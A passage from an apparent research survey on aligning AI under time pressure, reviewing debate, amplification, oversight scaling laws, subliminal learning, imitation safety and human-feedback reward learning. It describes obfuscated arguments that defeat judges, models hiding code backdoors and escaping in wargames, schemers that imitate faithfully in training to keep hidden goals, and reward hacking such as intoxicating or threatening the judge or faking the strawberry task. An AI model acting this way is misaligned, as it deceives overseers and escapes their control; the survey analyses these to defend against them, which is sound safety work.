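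With no evidence, the judges did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, they passed 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. At this pass mark, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, the method looks like a cautious but useful filter. With two other pass marks, only 60% of the claims that passed were true, compared with 49% if every claim had passed. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so a small change in how Ought combined their estimates made a large difference.

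Some of the mistakes happened because short quotations couldn't convey the necessary context. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, so no short quotation would have corrected the judges. In another case, a whole paragraph implied that a film was good, although no single sentence did. Ought expected that deeper trees and rebuttals in the rebutter's own words would fix many of these problems, but hadn't tried either.

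Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, applied the idea to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a model to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People could judge the results quickly without having read the book, which is what amplification is meant to make possible. The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books.

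These projects did not lead to deeper trees. Later models could take in a whole novel at once, so nobody needed to split it up, and Ought moved on to research tools and software for splitting up tasks given to language models. The million-step puzzle is a much more impressive example of splitting up a task, but it came with a procedure that anyone could follow. None of these experiments shows that a tree can understand something its members could not have understood alone, an ability Christiano's plan eventually requires.

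A team could test directly whether splitting a question into smaller ones works. It could choose a question from its own field that took an expert several weeks to answer, hide the answer, and run decomposition trees with two, four and six levels. If the answers stop improving with depth, either the question doesn't split or the people splitting it aren't good enough. The experiment wouldn't show which, but in an emergency the team should respond the same way in either case, by giving that kind of question to somebody who can read all the material.

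### Flaws that nobody can find

Some questions split easily into parts that look reasonable but don't help answer them. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people tried debate on physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

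A simple illustration uses a number 617 digits long. A quick mathematical test proves that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater insists that it is, claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but to show which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and that could take more computing power than anybody has. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

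A judge could probably learn to distrust that particular trick. Ordinary questions allow a subtler version:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would help your case if everyone accepted it.
4. Repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong, some of these subclaims will be false, and nobody will know which. The researchers believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. The honest arguments were also long, and the honest side often couldn't win unless the judge was at least 99% confident about a single step, which is a lot to expect of a non-physicist.

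Writing everything out for the judge doesn't solve this problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a person can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

Barnes and Christiano, the latter of whom invented amplification, thought that the problem might seriously limit amplification as well as debate, because a person who combines subanswers is in much the same position as the judge. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless many steps fail. They also believed that many important decisions have no such argument. In complexity theory terms, people can rely on debate between realistic debaters only for problems in MA, a class much smaller than PSPACE in which the right answer has a proof short enough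 to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a partial answer by changing who has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither model knows where the mistake is, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and the claim fails because the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. An honest estimator can do this, on average, with about as much compute as a dishonest prover.

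This protects the judge by rejecting some true claims. Suppose an honest argument has 100 independent steps and needs them all. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if the estimator gives each step 99%, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. No single estimate is off by more than one percentage point, so the prover has very little basis for challenging any of them. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly affect the conclusion. An argument with three separate lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough, easily meets this requirement, but long chains of necessary steps do not. Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters often had to rely on such chains.

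The main theorem in the first version, from June 2025, contained an error in how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the current version appeared in July 2026. This is how research should work, but thirteen months is more than twice as long as the emergency. A team that adopted a new safety proof in the emergency's first week might never learn the proof was wrong.

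The practical test takes less work. The team can assign debaters to defend answers it knows are false and count how often they win. The problems should be as long and delicate as the ones the team cares about, because short problems leave debaters little room to hide a flaw.

### Judges weaker than the model

How well oversight works also depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They had language models of different strengths play each other, and fitted a line showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. A 400-point lead means voters would prefer the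 stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the first overseer:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help the villagers find the one killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model hid in a program | 10.0% |
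| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. The effect of capability is more encouraging. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained nothing, so it may be worth using the best trusted model as the judge. When the task was to hide faults in programs, greater capability helped attackers more than inspectors. More capable attackers gained because more of their sabotaged programs worked as intended, and the faults that did work were no better hidden.

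In Christiano's proposal, no judge has to face such a gap, because in each round the overseer and its helpers should together be only slightly weaker than the new model, or even stronger. But the percentages above already allow for small steps. In Engels and colleagues' calculation, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and the percentages assume the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so if each of seven rounds had a 90% chance, all seven would have a 48% chance. However, the overseers in the calculation didn't have a tree of helpers, so the estimates may be too pessimistic for amplification.

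They are also rough estimates. The models were only playing assigned roles, a third model decided who had won the wargames, and the models that played are all now well out of date. A team could repeat the exercise with its current models in a few days. The important comparison is between the amplified system and the next model the team plans to train, with the new model instructed to sabotage its work.

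### What distillation passes on

The model that learns from the amplified system's answers could pick up something that nobody can see in them, even if the answers are good and a careful judge approves every one.

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it could also pass on harmful behaviour. When the lists came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, the models trained on them gave harmful or hostile replies to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations,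 such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is a problem for amplification, because the obvious way to train each new model is to start from the last one. A flaw in the first model could then pass through every round, however carefully people checked the answers. Having a person write the final answers would probably weaken the effect, but models write nearly all of the training data in the later rounds.

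A team could look for inherited traits by training two students on the same teacher's answers, one starting from a model related to the teacher and the other from an unrelated model, and then questioning both on subjects far from the training material. If only the related student shows an odd preference, the teacher probably passed it on. Using the unrelated student would then be safer, provided that the team has access to an unrelated model of similar strength and some reason to trust it.

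### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Yudkowsky explained why he doubted that amplification could work at all, and Christiano answered him point by point. Yudkowsky started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who speaks no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for rearranging symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. If the room can understand Chinese when the man doesn't, the man has no way to make its answers reflect what he wants. For example, he couldn't use it to order his favourite dish. Yudkowsky feared that a tree of copies would be a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which decent people operate a machine whose purpose none of them can see.

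Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't always make an aligned whole, but he thought misalignment comes from specific pressures that push a system towards the wrong results. His plan was to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning copies might carry out a harmful search without realising it, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He stated the condition that amplification has to meet but didn't show that amplification could meet it. One way to check would be to give a tree of copies a task whose harmful purpose is visible only when the pieces are put together, and see whether any copy objects.

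Yudkowsky also doubted that the tree would be capable enough. If each copy knows arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, he couldn't see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday equivalent. Christiano thought the best answer was to run experiments, and expected amplification to manage tasks that looked even harder to him. The closest work described here, on film reviews and book summaries, is still far from inventing new mathematics.

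A related worry is that the loop has no outside measure of progress, like winning a game of Go. A network that only learns to reproduce its own longer deliberations can't do better than those deliberations eventually would. Christiano also agreed that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believes that people who think for long enough reach good enough answers.

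They came closest to agreeing about imitation. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals by switching the computer's memory on and off. Yudkowsky liked the idea of imitating people exactly, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would add no hidden behavior. But he thought exact imitation was harder than being smarter than the person, just as a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. An AI that could imitate somebody perfectly would already be dangerously powerful, and the team would have had to build it without amplification's help. An imitation that was only good enough to fool people could hide anything that people can't detect.

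Christiano, who also doesn't count on perfect imitation, relies on a stronger overseer that can inspect the weaker model's thinking, and on ways to find the situations in which a model would behave badly. He called both hard problems, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that he was doomed. A team with six months would have to use whatever progress others had already made on them.

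Large language models have since weakened one of Yudkowsky's points, that imitating humans would require a dangerous AI. Developers had models that fluently imitated human writing years before they had anything like a superintelligence. But those models imitate imperfectly, and imperfect imitation was the case that worried him most.

### Is imitating people safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are much less worried about imperfect imitation. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, and its training strongly pushes it to imitate well. Cohen and Hutter therefore want strong arguments from anyone who claims that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction, and they reject six existing ones.

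Two of the six come from Yudkowsky. He suggested that predicting people well might require some part of the model to decide what to pay attention to, and that this part might seize the world's resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only affected a calculation inside a computer. A simple picture of the world that ends with that calculation explains everything the part has experienced, so it has no reason to adopt a more complicated one in which it can affect the planet. Yudkowsky also argued that a model able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan, and might use that ability against people. They answer that the model can work out a plan, such as a list of emails to send, without carrying it out.

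Christiano's argument is the strangest, and he considers it only possibly correct. One of the many explanations a predictor has to consider for its data is that intelligent beings somewhere are broadcasting imitations of human behaviour, hoping the predictor will take the imitations seriously and repeat "mistakes" the beings slip in later for their own benefit. Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would have to pick our world from all the worlds worth exploiting. An explanation that picks our world in the same way but leaves out the beings is simpler and fits the data equally well.

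David Krueger proposed that a learner might confuse doing something as a person would with doing it optimally, because optimal behavior can be a simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter think that a model smart enough to take over the world could notice that the people in its data never take over the world. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that mistakes itself for the superintelligence in a story and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors can't write takeover plans that work.

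Hubinger and colleagues make the remaining argument, that a model with its own goal might imitate people faithfully during training so that training doesn't change the goal, and act on it later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the scheming part of the model would only approve the output of the part that imitates. A component that approved everything could do the same, so further training should gradually remove the scheming part. They are less confident about this reply because it depends on how the network is built, and it becomes more complicated when the same parts of the network both imitate and scheme.

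Cohen and Hutter's central argument seems strong for a model that has only learned to imitate individual people. A team in an emergency probably wouldn't have such a model, because developers also train their best models on reward, and Cohen and Hutter regard highly competent systems that plan for the long term as a real extinction risk. Amplification also weakens the argument. After the first round, the model imitates a person plus a tree of helpers, and the fact that no human has ever done something is weaker evidence that such a tree won't do it. Even a harmless imitator could give bad advice about alignment.

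The model might also stop learning. People working on a hard problem understand it better after three months than after three days. Wyeth, who wants to imitate a whole person, thinks a good enough imitation would learn in the same way. A critic compared this to showing a network how a chess program improved from beginner to grandmaster, and expecting the network to continue to superhuman play by imitation alone. The team could add another kind of training to keep the model learning as it works. This would probably produce a better researcher, but Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply to it.

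## How to teach an AI a human-based reward in a few months

Any further training would probably use reward, so a team that can't rely on imitation alone needs a reward it can trust. Armstrong's emergency learning is meant to provide one by adding labelled examples to the strawberry task, so that the AI doesn't just learn to do whatever gets the button pressed.

### The five kinds of example

1. Simple examples. The AI moves the strawberry or fails to, and gets the reward it earned. It stays in its room, and the judge is sober, rested and under nobody's influence.
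2. Doubtful examples. The judge slips and hits the button, or presses it to get home sooner. The team gives each of these rewards a score from −1 to 1.
3. Extreme negative examples. The AI gets its reward by making the judge drunk, swapping the task description or playing a tape that convinces the judge the room is haunted. The team labels all of these as bad, even though the AI received the reward.
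4. Hypothetical negative examples. The team describes things that nobody should try, such as killing the judge or sending out other programs to seize the button.
5. Known properties of good and bad behaviour. For example, an AI that uses a different approach on each judge is probably manipulating them.

A doubtful reward counts as legitimate if its score is 1, random if it is 0, and a penalty if it is −1. Armstrong gives no formula for the scores in between, but the simplest is to multiply the reward by its score. If the button is worth 10 points, a press from a tired but attentive judge might score 0.6 and count as 6. A press from a judge who only wanted to stop the AI's nagging might score −0.5 and count as −5.

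Armstrong wasn't sure whether the properties were a kind of example or part of the design of the learning process. He included them because a team's bad examples will differ only in ways the team thought of, so an AI that looks for the nearest plan nobody has ruled out can find one the team missed. A general property can catch some of these plans. For instance, if the AI does the same thing whatever its task, it may be getting its reward by manipulating the judge.

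The extreme examples require an AI to try these tricks, and a superintelligent AI might end up controlling the person who was supposed to write the label. Armstrong would therefore have a simpler, weaker version act out the examples, and train the stronger AI on the records. But the records contain only tricks that the weaker AI could manage. The hypothetical examples partly make up for this, because people can describe tricks that no existing AI could carry out.

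None of this shows an AI how to run the world, which is why Armstrong trusted the method mainly to prevent extreme actions. An AI that governed the world would face choices that nobody has labelled, such as how many new people there should be. The method therefore suits an AI that has a modest job and should leave everything else alone.

### Eight episodes and a ninth

Suppose that the team describes each episode by four yes/no features and labels eight episodes:

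| What happens | Strawberry on plate? | Button pressed? | Judge alert? | AI leaves judge and button alone? | Reward deserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does the job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It drops the strawberry | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It drops the strawberry while the judge sleeps | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| It fails, but a drunk judge presses anyway | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
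| It presses the button itself | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It gets the judge drunk | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| It does the job, then threatens the judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It does the job, but locks the judge out | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Two simple rules fit all eight labels:

- **Rule A:** the AI deserves the reward if the strawberry is on the plate and the AI left the judge and the button alone.
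- **Rule B:** the AI deserves the reward if an alert judge pressed the button and the AI left the judge and the button alone.

In a ninth episode, the AI puts the strawberry behind the plate, so that it looks to the judge as if it is on the plate. The judge is alert and presses the button. Rule A gives no reward and Rule B gives the full reward. An AI that learned Rule B would still have the original problem, except that it would avoid drunk judges and crude tampering.

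Four yes/no features can combine in 16 ways, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The eight labels leave 2⁸ = 256 of them, and half of those reward the trick. A label for the ninth episode would cut the number to 128, and labels for the seven remaining combinations would leave only one rule. But thirty features can combine in more than a billion ways, so a real team couldn't label every combination.

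A commenter on *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a critique of Armstrong's later work, describes a better approach. The system finds every rule that seems reasonable, makes up cases where those rules give different answers, and asks people about those cases. The critic replies that people give contradictory answers about unusual cases and can't reliably say what they value. This objection is strong if people are asked what to do with the future, but not if they are asked whether a strawberry is on a plate. For the strawberry question, the team mainly has to make sure that whoever writes the label can see behind the plate.

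### Reward models and imagined behaviour

Researchers have since built most of the parts of this scheme, usually without Armstrong's categories in mind. The best-known part is the learned reward model. In 2017, Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained one by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. They assumed that the chance of somebody preferring clip A to clip B was

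e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R is the score that the reward model gives a clip. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they match people's choices as well as possible, and a second program then learns to behave in ways that score highly. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same method to turn language models into helpful assistants.

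This method allows for random mistakes, but it has no equivalent of Armstrong's doubtful examples. A comparison from a bored judge counts as much as one from a careful judge. A team could easily fix this by recording the conditions of each judging session and giving the bad sessions less weight.

Hypothetical examples came later. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) starts with a runaway train that will hit several people unless the driver diverts it towards one. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible and someone who refuses to harm a bystander disagree about this case, but they agree whenever one of the tracks is empty. If a program learned only from labels for ordinary days on the railway, it would have no way to distinguish between the two people's objectives.

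Their method, ReQueST, makes up the informative cases. It first learns to predict how the world responds to actions, then searches for four kinds of imagined episode:

- ones on which several reward models disagree;
- ones that get a very high predicted reward, because some of these will be reward hacking;
- ones that get a very low predicted reward, to check that the model knows what is dangerous;
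- ones unlike anything that already has a label.

For each kind, it picks the episode τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the episode fits the search, p measures how realistic it is, and λ sets how much realism matters. If λ is zero, people may not be able to make sense of the result. If λ is very high, the search finds only ordinary behaviour. Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users, meaning programs that already knew the right labels. In a navigation task, the finished agent never entered an unsafe area, while agents trained by older methods failed 75% of the time.

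*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used feedback from real people to teach an agent to collect three apples in a simulated arena. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then spent ten hours rating 700 short clips generated by this network, drawing a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

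One version of the arena closely resembles Armstrong's button. The reward depended on the distance between two blocks, which an agent could change by bumping into them. An ordinary agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which gave it the maximum reward for the rest of the episode, and hardly did the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it still sometimes touched the blocks when the arena was small. In a version with cliffs instead of blocks, the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent collected all three, but only after falling off the cliffs at least 900 times in training.

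When people could only label moments as good, neutral or unsafe, the agent barely collected one apple, because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed it eating any. The curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so its best strategy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers had to write an extra reward for eating it.

At 70 clips an hour, ten people working 30 hours a week could score 21,000 clips a week, so scoring would take little of a six-month emergency. The simulator is a bigger obstacle. Rahtz and colleagues needed 160 hours of recordings to simulate one small arena, and a team would need a simulator that includes people to simulate an AI manipulating a judge. The method also assumes that people can recognise unsafe situations. Rahtz and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future AI, which could tamper in ways that nobody notices.

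### What a team would use now

By 2025, developers often used an ordinary program instead of a reward model when a program could check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers to maths problems and code that passed tests. It avoided learned reward models for this training because an AI can learn to exploit them during long training, but it still used them for qualities such as helpfulness. When no program can check the answer, developers often have another language model judge it by following written instructions. Gandhi and colleagues used both methods in 2026.

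A team could combine these methods for the strawberry task. A camera and a simple program can check whether the strawberry is on the plate. A language model can read a record of the episode and look for signs that the AI interfered with the judge, using Armstrong's examples as its instructions. It can also describe thousands of hypothetical episodes in words, which removes much of the need for a simulator. People would then label the episodes on which several such judges disagree. Setting this up would take weeks rather than months if the team had a language model it trusted as the judge.

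### Using what a model already knows about people

A language model also learns a detailed picture of people by predicting what they write. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth considered whether such a picture could solve most of the alignment problem.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the facts about its trees, but it doesn't label which molecules make up a tree. Similarly, a model that predicts people well must contain information about what they value, and the hard part is finding it. This is easier in neural networks because they can't represent every molecule and have to use summaries, so researchers can often find a simple internal signal for "tree". Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would form a similarly simple representation of human values.

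The next step is to train the AI on human feedback while giving it access to this representation. Feedback is never a perfect guide to what people value, but an AI that already has an idea of human values can score well by using that idea. In the strawberry example, an existing idea of what the judge wants leads to Rule A. But if the labels come straight from the button, every judge who falls for the trick provides evidence for Rule B. The feedback has to be good enough for the AI to connect it with human values, but not so detailed that the AI learns how people produce the labels, including their mistakes. Wentworth says this middle ground may not exist. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

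According to the critique quoted earlier, the representation probably would not last. With enough computing power, a network trained only to predict would do better by describing people in more physical detail than they use themselves, and it would then apply their values to new situations differently than those people would. This seems unlikely to matter within six months, because no network is close to predicting well without summaries. A more immediate problem is that today's models are trained on a lot of text about how companies train and grade AI, so they probably also have a ready-made concept of "what the graders will reward", which an AI could adopt just as easily.

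### How well models predict people's choices

A team that wants to use a model's picture of people should first find out how accurate it is. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people it hadn't seen, the resulting model, Centaur, typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the same model without this training and 57% for specialised psychological models. These percentages are converted from the average negative log probabilities of the actual choices, which were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56.

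The training took only about five days on one graphics processor. A team could use even less computing power, because *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) matched Centaur on new people doing familiar experiments, with models less than a hundredth of its size. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the fourteen trained models did better than the best model without the training. An AI in an emergency would mostly meet new situations, so the result on new experiments matters more.

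Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them from start to finish. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a game of repeated choices between two options that pay different amounts, and it scored about as well as people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that on the same type of game, unlike people, Centaur didn't adjust its strategy to the number of choices left. In a task where the rules change, it kept following the old rule much more often than people did. These findings are compatible, because two players can get the same score in different ways, but they suggest that a team shouldn't use Centaur in place of a human judge over a long session.

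The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on data from about 208,000 people and found that the raw versions nearly always predicted human choices better. The gap was small, but larger in newer models. A team would therefore do well to predict people with a copy of its model saved before the assistant training. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality and questionnaire results made almost no difference.

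Long interviews help more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5:

| Method | Survey answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
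| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulations based on interviews closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between guessing the most common answer and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. In games with real money, however, the extra information didn't help, and the simulated players were still more rational than the real ones. A reward has to capture something closer to what people do when they have something to lose than to what they say in a survey.

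Other results are worse. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions and tested it on 164 new ones, such as whether the person would share a particular article. The average correlation between the simulated and real answers was only 0.20. Accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% using demographic facts alone and 62.9% for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can have a low average error by predicting what people are generally like, without learning anything about the individual.

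Emergency learning may not need much more than a model of the typical person. Nearly everybody agrees that an AI shouldn't threaten the person who judges it, so such a model could label most of the extreme examples. It would be a poor guide to questions on which people disagree. It would also reproduce people's mistakes, because the data includes their mistaken choices. Even an alert judge will press the button if they can't see behind the plate, and an accurate model of the judge will predict that they press it.

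### Two slower routes

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for working out what a person wants without copying their mistakes. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal this, even if you prefer the simplest explanation. Somebody who loses at chess might be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models of the world. For example, someone who thinks "I don't want to go down that alley in case I get mugged" is comparing two imagined situations that are otherwise the same. He calls this kind of comparison a partial preference.

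The method collects a person's partial preferences, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It measures how strong each preference is, groups similar ones and extends them to new situations. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, then strengthen or weaken the others. The method adds the results into a single function for an AI to pursue, which favours compromises when preferences conflict. In Armstrong's example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

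Armstrong gave this route at least a 10% chance of being possible and thought some of its ideas would very probably help other methods. But it requires identifying what the ideas in a person's head refer to, which is an old unsolved problem. One reader valued happy experiences but had no way to tell which physical systems could have them, and couldn't see how ordinary machine learning would extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. According to the critique mentioned above, the agenda has too many hand-designed parts, given that large models and more computing power did better than careful human designs in fields such as image recognition. Emergency learning has far fewer parts and needs only a good enough boundary around bad behaviour.

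Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, would build the reward from the drives that make people care about each other. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes giving two of these drives to a hypothetical AI that learns the way a brain does, rather than to today's language models. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. In people, Approval Reward grows into pride in being honest or helpful. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips to keep them happy, so Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to make it respect what people want.

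For a human-based reward, the AI needs concepts for human emotions that programmers can find and label. It has to use those concepts when it thinks about people, and the resulting thoughts have to produce reward. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video of people and then looking inside the AI for those concepts. A detailed model of human emotions would help, but nobody has one.

He has three main fears about the resulting AI. It might care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears. It might be honest only until it became too powerful to catch. Or its desire for people to be happy might slowly override its respect for their wishes. He also expects an AI that seeks approval to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He would therefore make it dislike confusion, hoping that this would grow into pride in finding and explaining the truth, as he thinks it did in him.

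Byrnes would use such an AI to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options to people. He writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less. His next project is to study how differences in people's innate drives produce different personalities, which could show how strong each drive in an AI should be. A team that already had a language model and a button could collect its first thousand labelled episodes within days.

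## How hurried reward learning fails

Those first thousand episodes could mislead the AI in several ways. The team could spot some of these problems on paper before training, and others in the first training runs. Some would appear only after the AI's surroundings changed, and the team might never detect others because the AI would leave no sign of them.

### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

The chess player who might be weak, or might be losing on purpose, is one case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Together these produce the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation:

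p(R) = π.

An AI that watches a person can learn only their policy π, meaning what they would do in each possible situation. Any reward is compatible with that policy, because the planner, which turns a reward into behavior, could ignore the reward and produce π anyway. So even if the AI knew the whole policy, it couldn't rule out any reward.

For a small example, take the judge who presses the button both when the strawberry is on the plate and when it is hidden behind it. Suppose that not pressing is always worth 0. Each row of the table gives a possible value for pressing, and a way of choosing that leads to the same two presses:

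| What the judge wants | Value of pressing: on plate | Value of pressing: behind plate | How the judge chooses | What an AI with this goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry on the plate | 1 | −1 | Takes what looks like the best action | Put it on the plate |
| To press the button | 1 | 1 | Takes the best action | Get the button pressed, either way |
| Not to press the button | −1 | −1 | Takes the worst action | Stop the judge from pressing |
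| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Presses out of habit | Anything |
| A strawberry behind the plate | −1 | 1 | Takes what looks like the worst action | Hide it behind the plate |

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help find the right one when simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The three middle rows need little more than a record of what the judge did. The bottom row is the top row with two minus signs added. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as p would treat its opposite, and the two pairs are about equally simple.

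The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three middle ones, because it has to specify exactly where people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it.

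The missing information has to come from normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A common one is that people usually choose what is best for them and make random mistakes. This assumption rules out the perverse rows, and it underlies the formula that Christiano and Leike used to learn from pairs of video clips. But it treats a mistake that everyone makes every time as a preference, so hiding the strawberry would still count as success. Adding known biases helps, as does starting with a nearly rational planner and letting the data adjust it.

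The most useful assumption for a team in a hurry is that a labeller who is alert and can see behind the plate means what they write. Two labels from such a person, one approving the first press and one rejecting the second, leave only the top row. Armstrong's labelled examples therefore supply some of what his theorem shows to be missing. People also share many assumptions about each other's wants and mistakes, and a language model trained on their writing has probably learned many of them.

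Tests against human choices would never reveal this problem, because the team could infer the wrong goal from a model like Centaur even if it predicted every press correctly. Fortunately, theoretical analysis can reveal it.

### Too much training on a rough score

A thousand labels may be too few. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the results, but training on the same labels four times did not. The number needed depends on the task, since the simulated backflip took only about 900 comparisons. A team would notice this problem within a day by testing the reward model on held-out labels.

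With more labels, a slower problem appears. As training continues, the AI's score from the reward model keeps rising, but the real quality of its behaviour rises for a while and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the reward model is only roughly right. Hard enough training leads the AI to behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Collecting enough human judgements to measure this would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers and scored the results with the large reward model.

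The simplest method is best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd),

where *a* sets how fast the answers improve at first and *b* how quickly the gains wear off. The distance *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of how much the chosen answers differ from what the model would normally write. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

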